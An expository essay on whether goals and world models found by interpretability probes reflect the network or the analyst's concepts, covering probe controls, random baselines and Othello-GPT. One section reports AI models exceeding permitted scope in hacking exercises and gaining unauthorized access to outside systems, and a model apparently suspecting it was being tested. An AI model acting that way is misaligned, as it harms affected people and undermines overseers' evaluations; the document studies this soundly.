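# Are the goals and world models found inside neural networks artifacts of the analyst's concepts?

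## The question and the terms it needs

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior comes from training on examples, and nobody writes out the steps it uses to reach its answers. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to recover those steps by looking inside the network. They report finding detectors for dog snouts, maps of a game board, beliefs about whether a test is under way, and hidden motives. They describe these findings in human words, and in each case a person decided what to look for and how. How much of such a report describes the network, and how much comes from the researcher's concepts and methods?

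In a well-known study, *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on written records of games of Othello, a board game, and concluded that it had formed an internal model of the board. The records contained only moves, such as A4 or H6, with no board and no rules. This conclusion is ambiguous. It could mean that the network's calculations contain the state of the board and use it. It could also mean only that a researcher who knows Othello can compute the board from numbers found in the network. The second claim is much weaker, since anyone who knows Othello can compute the board from the list of moves alone.

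### Layers, activations, directions and features

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. The Othello network has eight layers, and each produces 512 numbers for every move in the record. Language models, which predict the next piece of a text, work the same way on a much larger scale.

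Two numbers mark a point on a sheet of paper, and by the same arithmetic 512 numbers mark a point in a space of 512 dimensions, which researchers call activation space. A direction in this space defines a weighted sum. If the activations are a₁, a₂, …, a₅₁₂ and the direction is v₁, v₂, …, v₅₁₂, then v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + v₅₁₂a₅₁₂ measures how far the point lies along that direction. A single neuron, meaning one of the 512 numbers, is the special case where one weight is 1 and all the others are 0. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that researchers turned from neurons to directions because single neurons often respond to several seemingly unrelated things. To read a chosen property from the activations, a researcher can train a small predictor called a probe. A linear probe uses only weighted sums of this kind.

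Researchers usually call what they find inside a network a "feature", but they use the word in two ways. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) uses it for a property of the input that a person can understand. Given the word "dog", for example, a network may encode "animal" and "has four legs". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a direction or set of directions inside the network, and treats whether a feature means anything to a person as a separate question that needs its own evidence.

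Many authors switch between the two. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher of cognitive science, collects examples from two founding papers. One of them places features inside the network, joined by weights, but elsewhere treats them as things in the picture, such as a cat's whiskers. The essay proposes using an old distinction from the philosophy of mind between a representation's content, which is what it represents (the whiskers), and its vehicle, which is whatever carries that content (a direction in activation space). *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) makes this distinction in its notation. A feature is a pattern in the input, a feature vector is the direction that encodes it, and a third quantity measures how strongly the pattern is present.

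Distinguishing the vehicle from its content matters because a researcher can be right about one and wrong about the other. For example, a researcher may correctly find that a weighted sum rises on a certain set of texts, which is a fact about the vehicle, but be wrong about the content in claiming that the sum stands for dishonesty.

### What would make the claim true

A world model is an internal encoding of the state of the situation that the data describe. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turn this into a condition that an experimenter can check. For Othello, let W be the game as played, and let M be a simplified state that lists each of the 64 squares as empty, black or white. One route from W to M is to look at the board; call this function φ. The other route has three steps: write down the moves (α), run the network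 on them as far as some layer (f₁), and apply a readout to the activations there (g). The layer contains the world model M if both routes give the same answer:

φ(W) = g(f₁(α(W)))

In practice the two sides agree only approximately. A more serious problem is that the condition is too easy to meet. If g can be any function, it can replay the whole game from whatever trace of the moves remains in the activations, in which case g, rather than the network, has computed the state of the game. The researcher must therefore restrict g in advance to a class of simple functions, such as linear ones.

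Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add further conditions to rule out trivial cases. A world model counts as learned only if no equally simple function recovers it from the raw input. A linear function can roughly recover some geography from counts of which words occur near each other, so the network may have contributed little to a map of the world found inside a language model. A world model counts as emergent only if no equally simple function recovers it from the output. A network trained to judge the mood of a text, for example, has to represent the mood somewhere, so finding it there would not meet this condition. A world model counts as causal if the output depends on it in the way the world model predicts. In a network trained on Amazon reviews, for example, researchers got favorable text when they held one neuron at a value of one and unfavorable text when they held it at zero. Good performance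 alone does not show that a program has a world model. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and few people would call the table a model of the game.

Beliefs and goals require more than encoded content. A network that processes the sentence "Paris is in Italy" must encode what the sentence says, but that encoding is a belief only if the network's later computation treats the content as true, whether or not the output mentions it. A goal is an outcome that the network's outputs tend toward across varied situations because of something inside the network. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a language model that researchers deliberately trained to have a hidden motivation. The model put chocolate into every recipe, asked for tips and broke coding conventions. Attributing these behaviors to a motivation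 means claiming that they share a cause inside the model. The researchers knew this was true here because they had trained the motivation into the model.

### Where the analyst's choices enter

Even with the careful definition of a world model, the researcher must pick M and decide what counts as simple. Researchers make such choices about the concept they look for, the form of readout, the data, and the name they give the result.

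Every researcher begins with an ontology, a set of concepts for dividing up the world, and the network may divide it differently. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person might do such sums by carrying. The network instead learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which treats numbers roughly as positions on circles, and researchers understood it only in retrospect. Someone who searched the activations for carried digits would have missed it. Sharkey and colleagues contrast this kind of search, which starts from a concept and looks for a matching part of the network, with work that first takes the network apart and then asks what each part does. Starting from the parts postpones the choice of concepts but does not avoid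 it, because someone still has to describe the parts.

Different kinds of probe can give different answers about the same network. When Li, Hopkins and colleagues used linear probes to classify each square of the Othello board as black, white or empty, the error rate never fell below 20 percent at any layer, close to the roughly 27 percent for an untrained network. Probes with one extra layer cut the error to 1.7 percent. A researcher who used only linear probes would have reported that the network held little information about the board.

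The data matter because a method can separate two properties only if they vary separately in the examples. Suppose every cheerful text in a collection is about holidays and every gloomy one is about taxes. A direction that sorts the texts perfectly might encode mood, topic, or a mixture, and we could not tell which from this collection. Joshi and colleagues make the same general point about sentiment and topic. They add that when a network spreads a concept over several directions, probes trained on different datasets may each find a different direction, each giving a valid but partial view of the concept.

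The last element is the name an analyst gives to a feature or mechanism. As the title of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) suggests, the name "coffee" may fit the examples that prompted it but fail on later ones. Barez and colleagues cite the label "borzoi detector" (a borzoi is a breed of dog) as an example of human choice in describing a mechanism. Verbs need the same care. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as saying more than the method had established, often because of words like "encodes". They attributed this to a young field's unsettled vocabulary and did not conclude that the findings were unreliable.

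### Three verdicts on a finding

A finding can involve a choice and still be true, and simple geometry shows why. One person marks three points A, B and C on a sheet of paper and places a pair of axes over them, with the origin at C. A second person rotates the axes about C by roughly 37 degrees, so that x′ = 0.8x + 0.6y and y′ = −0.6x + 0.8y.

| Point | First axes | Turned axes |
|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 0) | (4, −3) |
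| B | (5, 10) | (10, 5) |
| C | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

"A and B have the same first coordinate" is true on the first axes and false on the turned ones, but neither person has made a mistake, because the sentence is about the axes as well as the points. Once the axes are named, it is as objective as any other sentence. The distance from A to B is 10 on both sets of axes, and the angle at A is a right angle on both, so statements about them don't need to name the axes. Mathematicians call such quantities invariant. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) defines a function f as invariant under a set of transformations if f(g·z) = f(z) for every g in the set and every z. For instance, the absolute value of a number stays the same when the sign flips.

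Now suppose someone reports that A and B lie on a straight line. Any two points do, so the report would be the same whatever was on the paper, and naming the axes does not change that. The report is an artifact, a finding that the method or the analyst's choices would produce even if the thing claimed were absent. An analyst can test for an artifact by changing the object and keeping the method. If B moves, its coordinates change, so they carry information about B even though they depend on the axes. But A and B still lie on a straight line wherever B goes. Probing an untrained network applies the same test. The more flexible probes had an error of about 26 percent on random weights, compared with 1.7 percent on the trained network, which is good evidence that the Othello result is more than an artifact of the probe. This difference does not show that black, white and empty are the only terms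 in which to describe what the probe found.

That stronger verdict requires evidence that rules out the alternatives. A question is identifiable when the evidence allows only one answer, apart from harmless differences. For example, the three distances between A, B and C determine a triangle's size and shape, but not where it lies on the page or which way round it faces. Whether a question is identifiable depends on the evidence available. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one magnetized and one not, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

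The problem of the turned axes also arises in neural networks. An autoencoder is a model that converts activations into a new set of coordinates and then rebuilds the activations from them. If accurate rebuilding is the only requirement, any reversible mixing of the new coordinates does equally well, provided the rebuilding step undoes it. Joshi and colleagues point out that if one solution has one coordinate for speech and one for music, an equally good solution blends the two. Speech and music can be recovered from the pair of coordinates in either solution, but whether a particular coordinate represents speech depends on the choice of axes. Sparse autoencoders, which rebuild activations from a few active items in a large dictionary, narrow the choice, but several sparse solutions can still score about equally well.

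### Why it matters in practice

Safety investigations have begun to rely on claims about what a model was thinking. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs of a hacking exercise and had affected real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines what this revealed about the model. A month earlier the company had published a similar study, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), of four cases in which its models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that such inquiries "often hinge on what a model was 'thinking' when it acted".

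The natural language autoencoder is one tool for answering that question. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a written explanation, a second copy turns the explanation back into an activation, and training rewards the pair when the second activation is close to the original. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, the explanations showed signs 16 percent of the time that Claude suspected it was being tested, although its output never mentioned this. In ordinary use the figure was below 1 percent. Anthropic warns that the explanations can be wrong and sometimes include made-up details of the text the model was reading.

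Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, acknowledge that the model's underlying beliefs are unobservable, so they checked the measure indirectly. When they rewrote test material to make it more realistic, the signs of suspicion became rarer. This could happen because the model believes less often that it is being tested, or because an internal marker for artificial-looking text, with no bearing on how the model acts, is active less often. The rewriting experiment alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters to an investigator because, if the model believes it is being tested and acts on that belief, its good conduct in the test is weak evidence of how it will act elsewhere. That reason for doubt does not apply if the model only registers that the text looks artificial.

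## Probes and their controls

Much of the evidence that networks encode particular properties comes from probes. Controls can determine whether a probe would have scored as well if the network had computed nothing of interest, but a probe cannot show that the network's concepts differ from the researcher's.

### How a probe gets its score

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map of the world in Llama-2, a family of language models with between 7 and 70 billion weights. They ran the name of each place through the model and saved every layer's activations at the name's last token, a token being the word or fragment of a word that a language model processes as one unit. For n places and d activations, a layer yields a table A with n rows and d columns. A second table, Y, lists each place's latitude and longitude. The probe is a table of weights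 W, and training it means finding the W that minimizes

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predictions AW. The second penalizes large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training examples. λ sets the penalty's strength. Because the probe is linear, the best W has an exact formula, (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY, where I is the identity matrix. The language model's weights stay fixed.

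The researcher then tests the probe on examples left out of its training. For categories such as noun and verb, the usual score is accuracy. For quantities such as latitude, it is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average. An R² of 0 means the probe does no better than that guess, and an R² of 1 means its predictions are perfect.

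A high score may mean that the network has learned where places are, but there are other explanations. Names often reveal locations; for example, one string in the data, "Iowa's Dallas County", includes the state. A flexible probe may also have computed the locations itself, like the readout that replays a whole game of Othello. And if the same items appear in both the training and the test examples, memorization may be enough to produce the score.

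### Random labels

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to control for a probe learning the task itself. Their task was part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word in a sentence with one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. The activations came from ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might be tagged as a past-tense verb in every sentence. English grammar doesn't predict these tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognizing each word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

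| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units could learn nearly any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3 percent accuracy is weak evidence of how ELMo encodes grammar. Reducing it to 10 units lowered its accuracy on the real tags by a tenth of a point and removed much of its capacity to memorize. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and is a popular way to limit probes, did not reliably help.

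Selectivity also changed how two networks compared. A linear probe scored 96.6 percent on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 percent on an untrained network that received ELMo's word representations as input. Judged by accuracy, training the upper layers had made almost no difference, but selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Individual words were harder to recognize in the trained layer, so Hewitt and Liang inferred that the probe must have relied on something other than word identity there.

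Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) disputed that random tags are a fair comparison in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. In the control task, "love" must always be a noun or always a verb, so the task lacks the ambiguity that makes real tagging interesting, and its ideal solution is a lookup table. Preferring selective probes therefore means preferring probes that are bad at memorizing, although memorizing words is part of knowing a language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe got 74.48 percent of the random tags right, which would make it the least selective probe tested, but other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags is due to the probe alone. That assumption looks doubtful, because each random tag belongs to a word, and activations differ in how clearly they identify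 words. Selectivity is therefore safest for comparing probes on the same activations.

Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as a standard check, and note that when selectivity is low we cannot tell whether a probe used the intended structure or something spurious. Researchers now also design controls to test for a specific shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will recover the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284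 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

### Information that was there all along

Pimentel and colleagues had a more basic objection. Researchers often describe probing as a way to find out how much information a network's activations contain about some property. Information theory makes this precise. Write S for the sentence, R for the activations that the network computes from it, and T for the property, such as the part of speech of a given word. The mutual information I(T; R) measures how much knowing R reduces uncertainty about T. Since the network computes R from S alone, it cannot add anything about T that S lacked:

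I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

Suppose that no two sentences produce the same activations, which is almost certain when activations are long lists of real numbers. Someone could then, in principle, work out the sentence from its activations, so the activations must contain at least as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Since they can't contain more, the two amounts are equal. Pimentel and colleagues proved this for BERT, a language model from Google, but the argument doesn't depend on BERT or on training. It also holds for a network with random weights, as long as the network keeps sentences distinct. The bare finding that "information about grammar is present" is therefore an artifact, because it would be true whatever the network had learned.

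They concluded that anyone who wants to measure information should use the best probe available, because every probe gives a lower bound on the information and a weaker probe only loosens that bound. When they did this in eleven languages, BERT's activations beat a simple baseline on part-of-speech tagging in only five. The baseline was fastText, which gives each word the same list of numbers in every context. On a harder task, labelling the grammatical relation between two words, BERT did better in all eleven languages, but by at most 12 percent. Most words have few possible parts of speech, so a tagging probe can show little about what a network does with context.

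Preferring simple probes makes sense only if the question is how easily someone can extract the property. That question is reasonable because later layers of the network also have to extract whatever they use, and they can do only limited computation. But "easily" needs a definition, which Pimentel and colleagues left to future work.

### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offered a measure. Imagine that Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. With K possible labels, she sends a small first block at log₂K bits per label. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂p bits, so a label predicted with 90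 percent confidence costs about 0.15 bits and one at 50 percent costs a full bit. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. If the blocks end at positions t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total is

L = t₁ log₂K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels and the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1. When the activations have a clear structure with respect to the labels, the probe learns it from few examples and most of the data is cheap to send. When the probe has to memorize, it stays expensive for longer.

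Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a large probe. At ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without context, accuracy was higher on the random tags (96.3 percent) than on the real ones (93.7 percent). But the code was longer for the random tags, at 302 kilobits against 173 for the real ones. One layer up, the random tags took 515 kilobits and the real ones 96. Of the ten probe designs they tried at the lowest layer, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but none produced a shorter code for them. Code length also separated trained from random networks more sharply than accuracy did. On a different set of sentences, part-of-speech accuracy was 97.8 percent in the trained network and 95.7 percent in one with random upper layers, while the code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits.

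Analysts who score a probe by code length still choose what counts as simple, but they make that choice through the form of the probe and its training procedure, where others can see and vary it. *Pareto Probing* (2020) similarly argues that a researcher can game either accuracy or simplicity on its own, and should therefore treat probing as a trade-off between them.

### Encoded but not needed

A probe may easily extract a property that plays no part in what the network does. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe still identified tense from one of these networks with 82.8 percent accuracy, compared with 82.9 percent for a network trained on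 an equally large sample of mixed tenses and 50 percent for guessing.

Much of this came from the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words as input to the network. The researchers had taken these from a system already trained on a large body of text. When the same kind of network started with random embeddings, accuracy fell to about 63 percent, again with almost no difference between the past-tense and mixed versions.

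They also built a fully controlled artificial task in which networks had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and they inserted a "c" into a random half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Smaller networks retained less information about it, which suggests that networks with spare capacity pass along much of what they receive.

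The activations of such a network do encode tense, but this doesn't show that the network uses tense as a concept. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a failed probe can be more informative about whether a network uses a property than a successful one. Positive evidence of use requires an intervention such as amnesic probing, in which researchers remove a property from the activations and test whether the output gets worse.

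### Salmon and random networks

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts that a standard analysis of the time identified parts of the salmon's brain as significant predictors of the emotional situations. The analysis had run many statistical tests without correcting for their number. At the usual 5 percent threshold, 1,000 tests on pure noise will produce about 50 false positives.

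A network with random weights can serve the same purpose as the salmon. The paper describes a version of BERT with entirely random weights, where a careless analysis still finds activations that correlate with whether a film review is positive. Correcting for the number of tests solves this problem, but it doesn't help in the harder case where a probe beats guessing by a wide margin and would do just as well on a random network.

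The remedy is to change what the probe has to beat. The researcher makes B randomized copies of the network, trains the same kind of probe on each, and counts how many score at least as high as the probe on the real network:

p = (1 + number of randomized copies with score ≥ observed score) / (B + 1)

With B = 100 randomized copies, p is 4/101, or about 0.04, if three of them match or beat the real network. If none does, p is 1/101, the smallest value the test can give with 100 copies. Adding 1 to the top and bottom of the fraction keeps the false-positive rate at or below the chosen threshold, however few copies the researcher makes.

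*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three kinds of probe, using 100 randomized copies each time. One probe predicts the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's activations, averaged over each text. It does much better than chance at every layer, but its results at each layer are not distinguishable from those on the random networks. This is probably because a random network still gives each word its own distinctive numbers, from which a probe can learn which words go with good reviews. The result doesn't establish that BERT computes nothing about sentiment, since the experiment used only 1,000 sentences and the trained network's advantage grew steadily in the later layers.

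For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks. The other layers also contain the information, but much of it is already in the word embeddings and remains after passing through random layers. Pimentel and colleagues used a different method and likewise found that a word's part of speech can mostly be predicted from the word alone, without context.

The last test revisits Gurnee and Tegmark's world places in Pythia-160m, a much smaller language model than Llama-2. The randomized copies keep the trained embeddings and scramble only the layers above. The embeddings alone give an R² of about 0.45. Random layers make the coordinates harder to read, and R² falls to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers do only slightly better than the random ones, but the difference is not due to chance. By the last layer, the gap is about 25 times the typical variation among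 the random networks, mainly because those networks barely differ from one another.

These tests measure different things. Randomizing every weight shows whether training contributed anything to the score. Keeping the trained embeddings measures only what the layers above them contribute, and the baseline of 0.45 in that comparison comes from embeddings Pythia learned in training. Readers told only that a probe "beat a random network" can't tell which claim the test supports.

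### Floor, ceiling and headroom

One can also leave the network out of the baseline altogether. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each probe with what simple facts about the input already predict. The researcher first declares a restricted description O of the input. If T is the property and I is the full input, then

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

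Var(T | O) is the variance left in T once O is known, so the floor is the best R² that any predictor could reach from O alone, and the ceiling is the best it could reach from the whole input. The gap between them is the headroom, the range in which a probe can show that the network adds something. Garg then measures how much of that range the probe covers:

U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

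For Gurnee and Tegmark's place names, O consists of counts of every sequence of two, three or four characters in the name. Garg trained several kinds of predictor on these counts, using the same training examples as the original probe, and the best reached an R² of 0.61 for places around the world. The published probe on the largest Llama-2 model scored 0.91. Nobody can calculate the ceiling here, so Garg sets it to 1, the highest possible value. This gives U = (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = 0.30 / 0.39, or about 0.77. Spelling alone could account for two thirds of the raw score, but the activations also account for about three quarters of the variance that spelling leaves unexplained.

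| What the probe predicts | Floor from spelling | Probe R², 7B / 70B model | U, 7B / 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, world places | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| Location, US places | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.75 |
| Location, New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −0.17 / 0.04 |
| Date, historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 / 0.83 | 0.46 / 0.58 |
| Date, entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 / 0.89 | 0.75 / 0.86 |
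| Date, news headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 0.21 / 0.54 |

The New York City result looks quite different from the others because the smaller model's probe does worse than spelling, and the larger model's score of 0.36 falls inside the floor's margin of error, 0.29 to 0.37. Gurnee and Tegmark noted that the largest model did best on the city and suggested that larger models may form maps at that scale. Larger models may just as well be better at using the borough names and numbers in the strings, and these scores are consistent with both explanations.

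Garg's floor has its most striking effect on probes that predict attributes of a chatbot's user. In 2024 Chen and colleagues reported that probes on Llama-2-Chat could predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with accuracies from 0.94 to 0.98, and took this as evidence that the model builds an internal representation of the user. The floor, a classifier that saw only short runs of words and characters from the same conversations, scored between 0.92 and 0.98. Each published score lay within the floor's margin of error for that attribute.

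The conversations came from language models playing users with a given attribute, and the models made the attribute evident in what the users said. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those written by Llama-2-Chat, accuracy dropped to between 0.76 and 0.90, which suggests that the classifier had partly learned one model's style. These results don't show that Llama-2-Chat lacks a representation of its user. They leave so little room for a higher score that a model could score the same with or without such a representation. Testing for one would require conversations whose wording does not reveal the attribute.

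Low scores can mislead in the same way. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of simulated scientific studies, a task in which the floor and ceiling can be calculated exactly. To weight the studies properly, a network has to infer how much their true effects vary. On data where random sampling error swamped that variation, the probe's R² for the total weight fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and U barely changed (0.78 before, 0.82 after). R² fell because the new data contained less information to find, not because the network's representation had broken down.

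### What depends on the baseline

It would be wrong to dismiss probing entirely on this evidence. Llama-2's activations contain information about where places are that the spelling of their names does not provide, and BERT's middle layers help identify parts of speech more than random layers do. The claims about New York City and about chatbot users remain open. Garg's floors for Othello and for probes that separate true statements from false ones support some versions of the published claims and undercut others.

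Each of these verdicts depends on the choice of baseline. Pythia's embeddings predict the locations of world places with an R² of about 0.45, while spelling reaches 0.61 with Garg's stronger predictors, so a small network could clearly beat randomized copies of itself and still do worse than a predictor based on letter counts. A richer description of the input would raise the floor further. If O included each place's country, for example, U would measure only how well the activations locate places within countries. The floor is also an estimate, and a better predictor might raise it and lower U. Setting the ceiling to 1 makes U too low if the true ceiling is lower. For these reasons, Garg treats U for the published language-model probes as approximate, and recommends that researchers declare the baseline before looking at the probe's score and report a series of increasingly rich baselines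 where no single choice is obvious.

A high U would not settle whether the network represents places by latitude and longitude or the researcher supplied those coordinates. If the activations encoded only a place's country and region, a linear probe might still predict its coordinates fairly well, because it could learn from its training labels where each country and region lies. Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this by leaving whole regions out of the probe's training data. When they left out boroughs of New York, the probes located places there only slightly better than chance.

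## World models: the Othello network and tests beyond it

In Othello, unlike in geography, researchers can calculate the exact state of the world at every step, and they know the rules that link it to the right output. This makes the game useful for testing how far a reported world model depends on the researcher's concepts. Researchers can also test a network's behavior without examining its activations.

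### The game and the first result

In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the center. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's color. All trapped discs then flip to the player's color. A list of moves therefore shows directly which squares hold a disc, but finding a disc's current color requires working through the flips, and a disc may flip many times.

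Li and colleagues trained two versions of their network, Othello-GPT. One learned from championship games and the other from 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves. In both versions, the word "C4" began as a random list of numbers that contained no information about C4 being next to B4. After training, the synthetic version's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time and the championship version's 5.17 percent, compared with 93.29 percent for an untrained network. A version trained without any game that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves, still erred only 0.02 percent of the time, so the network had not simply memorized games.

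Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly, because only nonlinear probes could reliably classify squares as black, white or empty. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, raises the worry that a nonlinear probe may have computed the board state itself rather than reading it from the network. The probes scored poorly on an untrained network, but this only partly answers the worry, because a trained network might hold partial results that a nonlinear probe can complete.

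Li and colleagues got better evidence by intervening on the network. They chose a position and one disc, then adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for that disc changed to the other color. They repeated this at each later layer, because those layers could otherwise restore the original color. If the altered board had N legal moves, they compared these with the network's top N predictions and counted each missing legal move and each illegal prediction as an error. The average fell from 2.68 errors without the adjustment, when the predictions still fitted the original board, to 0.12 with it. On a second set of altered boards, which no legal game can reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The probe's training included no information about which moves were legal, so it is hard to see why the predictions would change in this way unless the network used the information the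 probe decoded.

### One square in two vocabularies

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept the synthetic network and the linear probe but changed the labels. They classified each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means that the disc belongs to the player about to move. Linear probes had reached about 75 percent accuracy with the labels "black", "white" and "empty", and they reached 99.6 percent with the new labels.

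Following E4 over two turns shows how the vocabularies differ. At the start, white has discs on D5 and E4, and black has discs on D4 and E5. Black plays E3, which traps the disc on E4 and turns it black. White replies on D3, which flips D4 to white and leaves E4 black.

| Position | Player to move | E4 by color | E4 by owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| After black plays E3 | White | Black | Yours |
| After white plays D3 | Black | Black | Mine |

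The player to move has changed, so the label for E4 has changed even though its disc has not. D4 keeps the label "yours" because its disc flipped from black to white when the turn changed.

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the vocabularies. Let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, let r be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Then

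c = r × t

and, equally, r = c × t. A linear probe, however, can only add. Suppose that the network stores r and t along separate directions and does not store their product. The probe then computes a score ar + bt + d, and we want this to be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. A disc is black when r and t are both +1 or both −1. The scores in these two cases are a + b + d and −a − b + d, which add up to 2d. A disc is white when r and t differ, and the scores in those two cases, a − b + d and −a + b + d, also add up to 2d. This sum would have to be positive for the black cases and negative for the white ones, so no choice of a, b and d works. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, which would explain why only flexible probes had found the colors.

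The result also depends on which positions are used to train the probes. If Li and colleagues had trained their linear probes only on positions with black to move, "black" and "mine" would have referred to the same pieces, and the probes should have succeeded. They would then have reported a linear code for color, but the probes would have failed on positions with white to move.

The task itself gives a reason to expect the network to use ownership. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) point out that the network predicts moves for both sides in turn, and that a move's legality depends only on which discs belong to the player making it. The task never requires the two fixed colors that people see when watching a game. Nanda and colleagues also found evidence that doesn't depend on a trained probe. Some of the network's attention heads, the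 parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier moves, took information only from the current player's moves, and others only from the opponent's.

### What the floors add

Garg used a floor, the score that simple facts about the input already allow, to show how much of the board someone could predict without working out any flips. The floor for classifying a square as black, white or empty was 0.62 given only the move number and the square's position. It rose to 0.80 when the description also included who had placed a disc on the square and how long ago, which gives the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. The ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board.

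| Labels | Floor without flips | Linear probe | Share of headroom, linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 | 0.89 |
| Mine, yours, empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Garg trained these probes on far fewer positions than the original studies did, so the scores are probably a little low. Even so, the first row would mislead a careful researcher. A linear probe for color does worse than a predictor that ignores flips, which suggests that the network records little more than where each player has placed discs. The second row shows that the same network encodes the results of the flips almost perfectly. Probing for color hid this structure, and using the predictor as a baseline would have made the mistaken conclusion look more secure.

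The floors are nearly equal for the two sets of labels, so changing the labels did not make the board much easier to predict from the moves. Although the researchers chose the labels "mine" and "yours", the jump from 0.74 to 0.99 comes from how well those labels fit the way the network encodes the board.

A vocabulary can fit the network well without being the only correct one. Nanda and colleagues found that the network also linearly encodes which discs have just been flipped, and that removing this signal changed its predictions. Linear probes use a separate direction for each of the three labels on each of the 64 squares, 192 in all. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) starts from the objection that such a list doesn't represent squares and colors as distinct concepts, and looks for the structure that the directions share.

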